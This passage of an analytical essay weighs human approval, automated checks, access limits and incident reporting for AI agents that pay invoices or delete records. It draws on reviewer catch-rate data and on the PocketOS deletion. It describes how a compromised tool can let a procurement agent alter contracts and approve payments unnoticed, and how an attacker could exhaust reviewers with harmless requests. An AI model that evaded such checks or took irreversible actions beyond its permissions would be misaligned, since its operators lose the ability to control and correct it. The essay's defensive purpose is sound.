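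Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to train reviewers in the errors to expect, have them regularly do the work without AI, enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks. Deployers could also plant known errors in the agent's work, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that slow them down, and that measuring reviewers is workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

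The kitchen-fittings firm can't rotate approvers much, because it has only one finance manager. The finance director could take over the approvals every fourth week, and the manager could match 20 invoices by hand each month. The vendor could plant errors by adding two fake invoices a week to the manager's queue, with payment disabled. Over six months she would see about 50. If she caught 20, the firm would know its approval step was probably stopping fewer than half of the wrong payments that reached it.

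A vendor should run the same kind of test before it sells the product and publish the results, including how they change over a long session. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals had dropped to about 5% after 50 prompts. A vendor that found a similar drop could recommend a maximum of 30 approvals per session, or have the product pause after 30. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A customer who saw a catch rate of 5% would be less likely to believe that its oversight was working.

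### Twenty dangerous actions a month

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 20 of them dangerous, and each kind of check works as well as it did in Anthropic's experiment. A person asked to approve each action would catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so about 17 would get through. An automated check would catch 89%, so about two would get through.

Adding human approval to the automated check would help little. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, the testers refused only six that the automated check had let through. At that rate, the reviewer here would catch roughly one extra dangerous command every nine months, while spending almost 28 hours a month on approvals at ten seconds each.

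Whether two missed actions a month are acceptable depends on what those actions do.

| What each dangerous action does | Assumed cost | Monthly loss if 17 get through | Monthly loss if 2 get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a file that staff can restore in minutes | $10 | $170 | $20 |
| Pays an invoice twice, and the supplier returns the money | $200 | $3,400 | $400 |
| Deletes customer records that have no backup | $100,000 | $1.7 million | $200,000 |

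If the agent only overwrites files, paying someone $40 an hour to approve everything would cost about $1,100 a month and save about $30, so the firm could reasonably skip human approval. If the errors are duplicate payments, the automated check saves about $3,600 a month and is clearly worth having, but the reviewer still costs far more than she saves.

If the agent can permanently delete records, even the better check leaves a loss that would ruin most small firms. A check that caught 99% would still leave an expected loss of $20,000 a month. The firm should remove the agent's permission to delete or make deletion reversible. If backups and a 48-hour delay, like Railway's, let the firm undo nine in ten deletions, permanent losses would fall from two a month to about one every five months. That is still too many at $100,000 each, so the firm should probably remove the permission as well.

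A reviewer might do better if she saw far fewer requests. In Anthropic's records, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, which would be 80 of the 10,000. If all 20 dangerous actions were among those 80 and the automated check blocked 18 of them, the reviewer would see 62 requests a month, or about three each working day. Two of the 62 would be dangerous, and if she caught one, she would halve the number of dangerous actions that got through. Nobody has tested whether people do that well with three requests a day, but a vendor could find out fairly easily.

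The 89% figure comes from commands whose danger was visible in the text. If the dangerous actions were instead payments to a fraudster's bank account that looked legitimate, and the check caught only 30% of them, 14 a month would get through. Customers also need to know how often a check stops harmless actions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this check would interrupt the agent about 100 times a month.

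### Approval, access and a name

Public bodies agree that a person should approve actions that are hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples, and IMDA lists permanent deletion, payments and sending messages. OpenAI already lets customers require approval for some actions like these. A developer should go further by listing every irreversible action in the product and requiring approval for those actions by default.

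The PocketOS deletion shows why customers can't easily write that list themselves. Few would have guessed that Railway's API carried out deletions immediately, when its dashboard let users undo them.

The six agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't clearly follow this advice, because a model judges the actions. Anthropic could reply that the judging model is separate from the one doing the work, and the agencies recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. But an auditor can't check a model's judgement as quickly as a fixed list of irreversible actions, which takes five minutes to read.

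Access limits still work when the reviewer is tired. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. Guidance should therefore list the fewest permissions each job needs and tell customers to keep other passwords and tokens out of the agent's reach. IMDA also suggests that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

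The firm has to make someone responsible for overseeing the agent. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations have to assign oversight to particular people and train them, because it doesn't arise by accident. The evidence on AI "employees" supports this, since managers at firms with agents on the organisation chart took less responsibility for work that an AI employee had supposedly done. A vendor can't appoint anyone at a customer's firm, but it can keep the agent's payments disabled until the customer names the person responsible. That person should understand the work and not benefit from approving it. A finance manager whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly would be a poor choice.

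The main reasons to name someone are that it takes almost no effort and gives the vendor a person to write to. No experiment has shown that it makes people catch more errors.

### Changes, incidents and advertisements

Before a vendor loosens a default, it should write to the accountable person. Anthropic's notice about auto mode went to whoever opened the first session. The vendor should state which actions will no longer need approval and how many of them the firm's agent took last month. The finance manager could then compare the change with the firm's written policy. The 30 days in the invoice table is a guess at how long this takes a small firm. Anthropic gave its Enterprise customers more than a month, so such a delay is practical. A vendor tightening a default after an accident should not wait.

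Deployment guidance should include incident reports because a vendor sees failures across all its customers, while each customer may see a serious one only once. Lion Air's managers could not consider the simulator test that Boeing kept from them. Similarly, a business can't learn from the deletion of another customer's database if the vendor never mentions it.

A useful incident report would give the model, the action, the permission setting, whether a person had approved the action and whether anyone could reverse it. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion, for example, leaves out the permission setting. The vendor should also publish the total number of actions its agents took, because three deletions in 1,000 actions are alarming but three in ten million may not be. The cyber agencies ask developers and governments to share information about threats, but their request mostly concerns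 attackers, and no attacker was involved in the PocketOS deletion.

The agencies come closest to addressing promotion when they ask developers to keep persuasive language out of the descriptions that agents use to choose tools, because models pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They make no such request about the descriptions that human buyers read, even though drivers who saw a more flattering description of the same car overestimated it more.

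A vendor could apply the agencies' rule to its own launch pages. If it advertises that an agent works unsupervised, it should list the failure rate and the required approvals beside the claim. OpenAI's figure of 75% of calls resolved without human assistance would be much more informative alongside the number resolved wrongly. Customer stories should include the actions the customer still checks by hand, as Anthropic's stories about auto mode did.

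### Would vendors publish this, and would anyone read it?

A vendor with 500 customers doesn't know every customer's setting, but it has seen many more settings than any one customer has, and it can publish the range. It can also include a trial in the product that runs the agent on the customer's own old invoices.

Some disclosures would help attackers, so a vendor should keep the exact wording that gets past its automated check private until it has fixed the check. Catch rates are less sensitive, but publishing them carries some risk. An attacker who learned that reviewers miss more after 50 approvals could send a batch of harmless requests first. Customers still gain more from knowing this than attackers do, because customers can limit the number of requests, and attackers could probably guess that reviewers get tired. The six cyber agencies evidently thought some openness was worth the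 risk, because they published several attack scenarios in their advice.

The objection that nobody reads long guidance is harder to answer. The agencies' document is 28 pages long, and Anthropic left its advice on manual approval until the end of a 16-minute post. The finance manager is unlikely to read either. A single page would help, and a vendor can build much of that page into the product by turning on approvals for irreversible actions by default and showing a short warning when someone raises a payment limit. Even so, nearly all the drivers in Singer and Jenness's study knew that they had to watch the road, and many still expected too much of the car. Guidance that people read and remember may not be enough to change how they work.

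A cautious vendor probably loses sales, at least at first. If it advertises "19 wrong payments per 1,000", it could easily lose customers to a rival that advertises "98% accurate", even though its error rate is slightly lower. Some of those customers might come back, if Gartner is right that buyers who expected full autonomy are unhappy when they discover how much checking they still have to do. But few vendors will want to be the first to take that chance.

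A common format would remove much of the disadvantage, because every vendor would have to report the same things in the same way. NIST or IMDA could write one. Some developers might welcome it, since a company whose model seldom breaks the rules would benefit from having its figure compared with a rival's.
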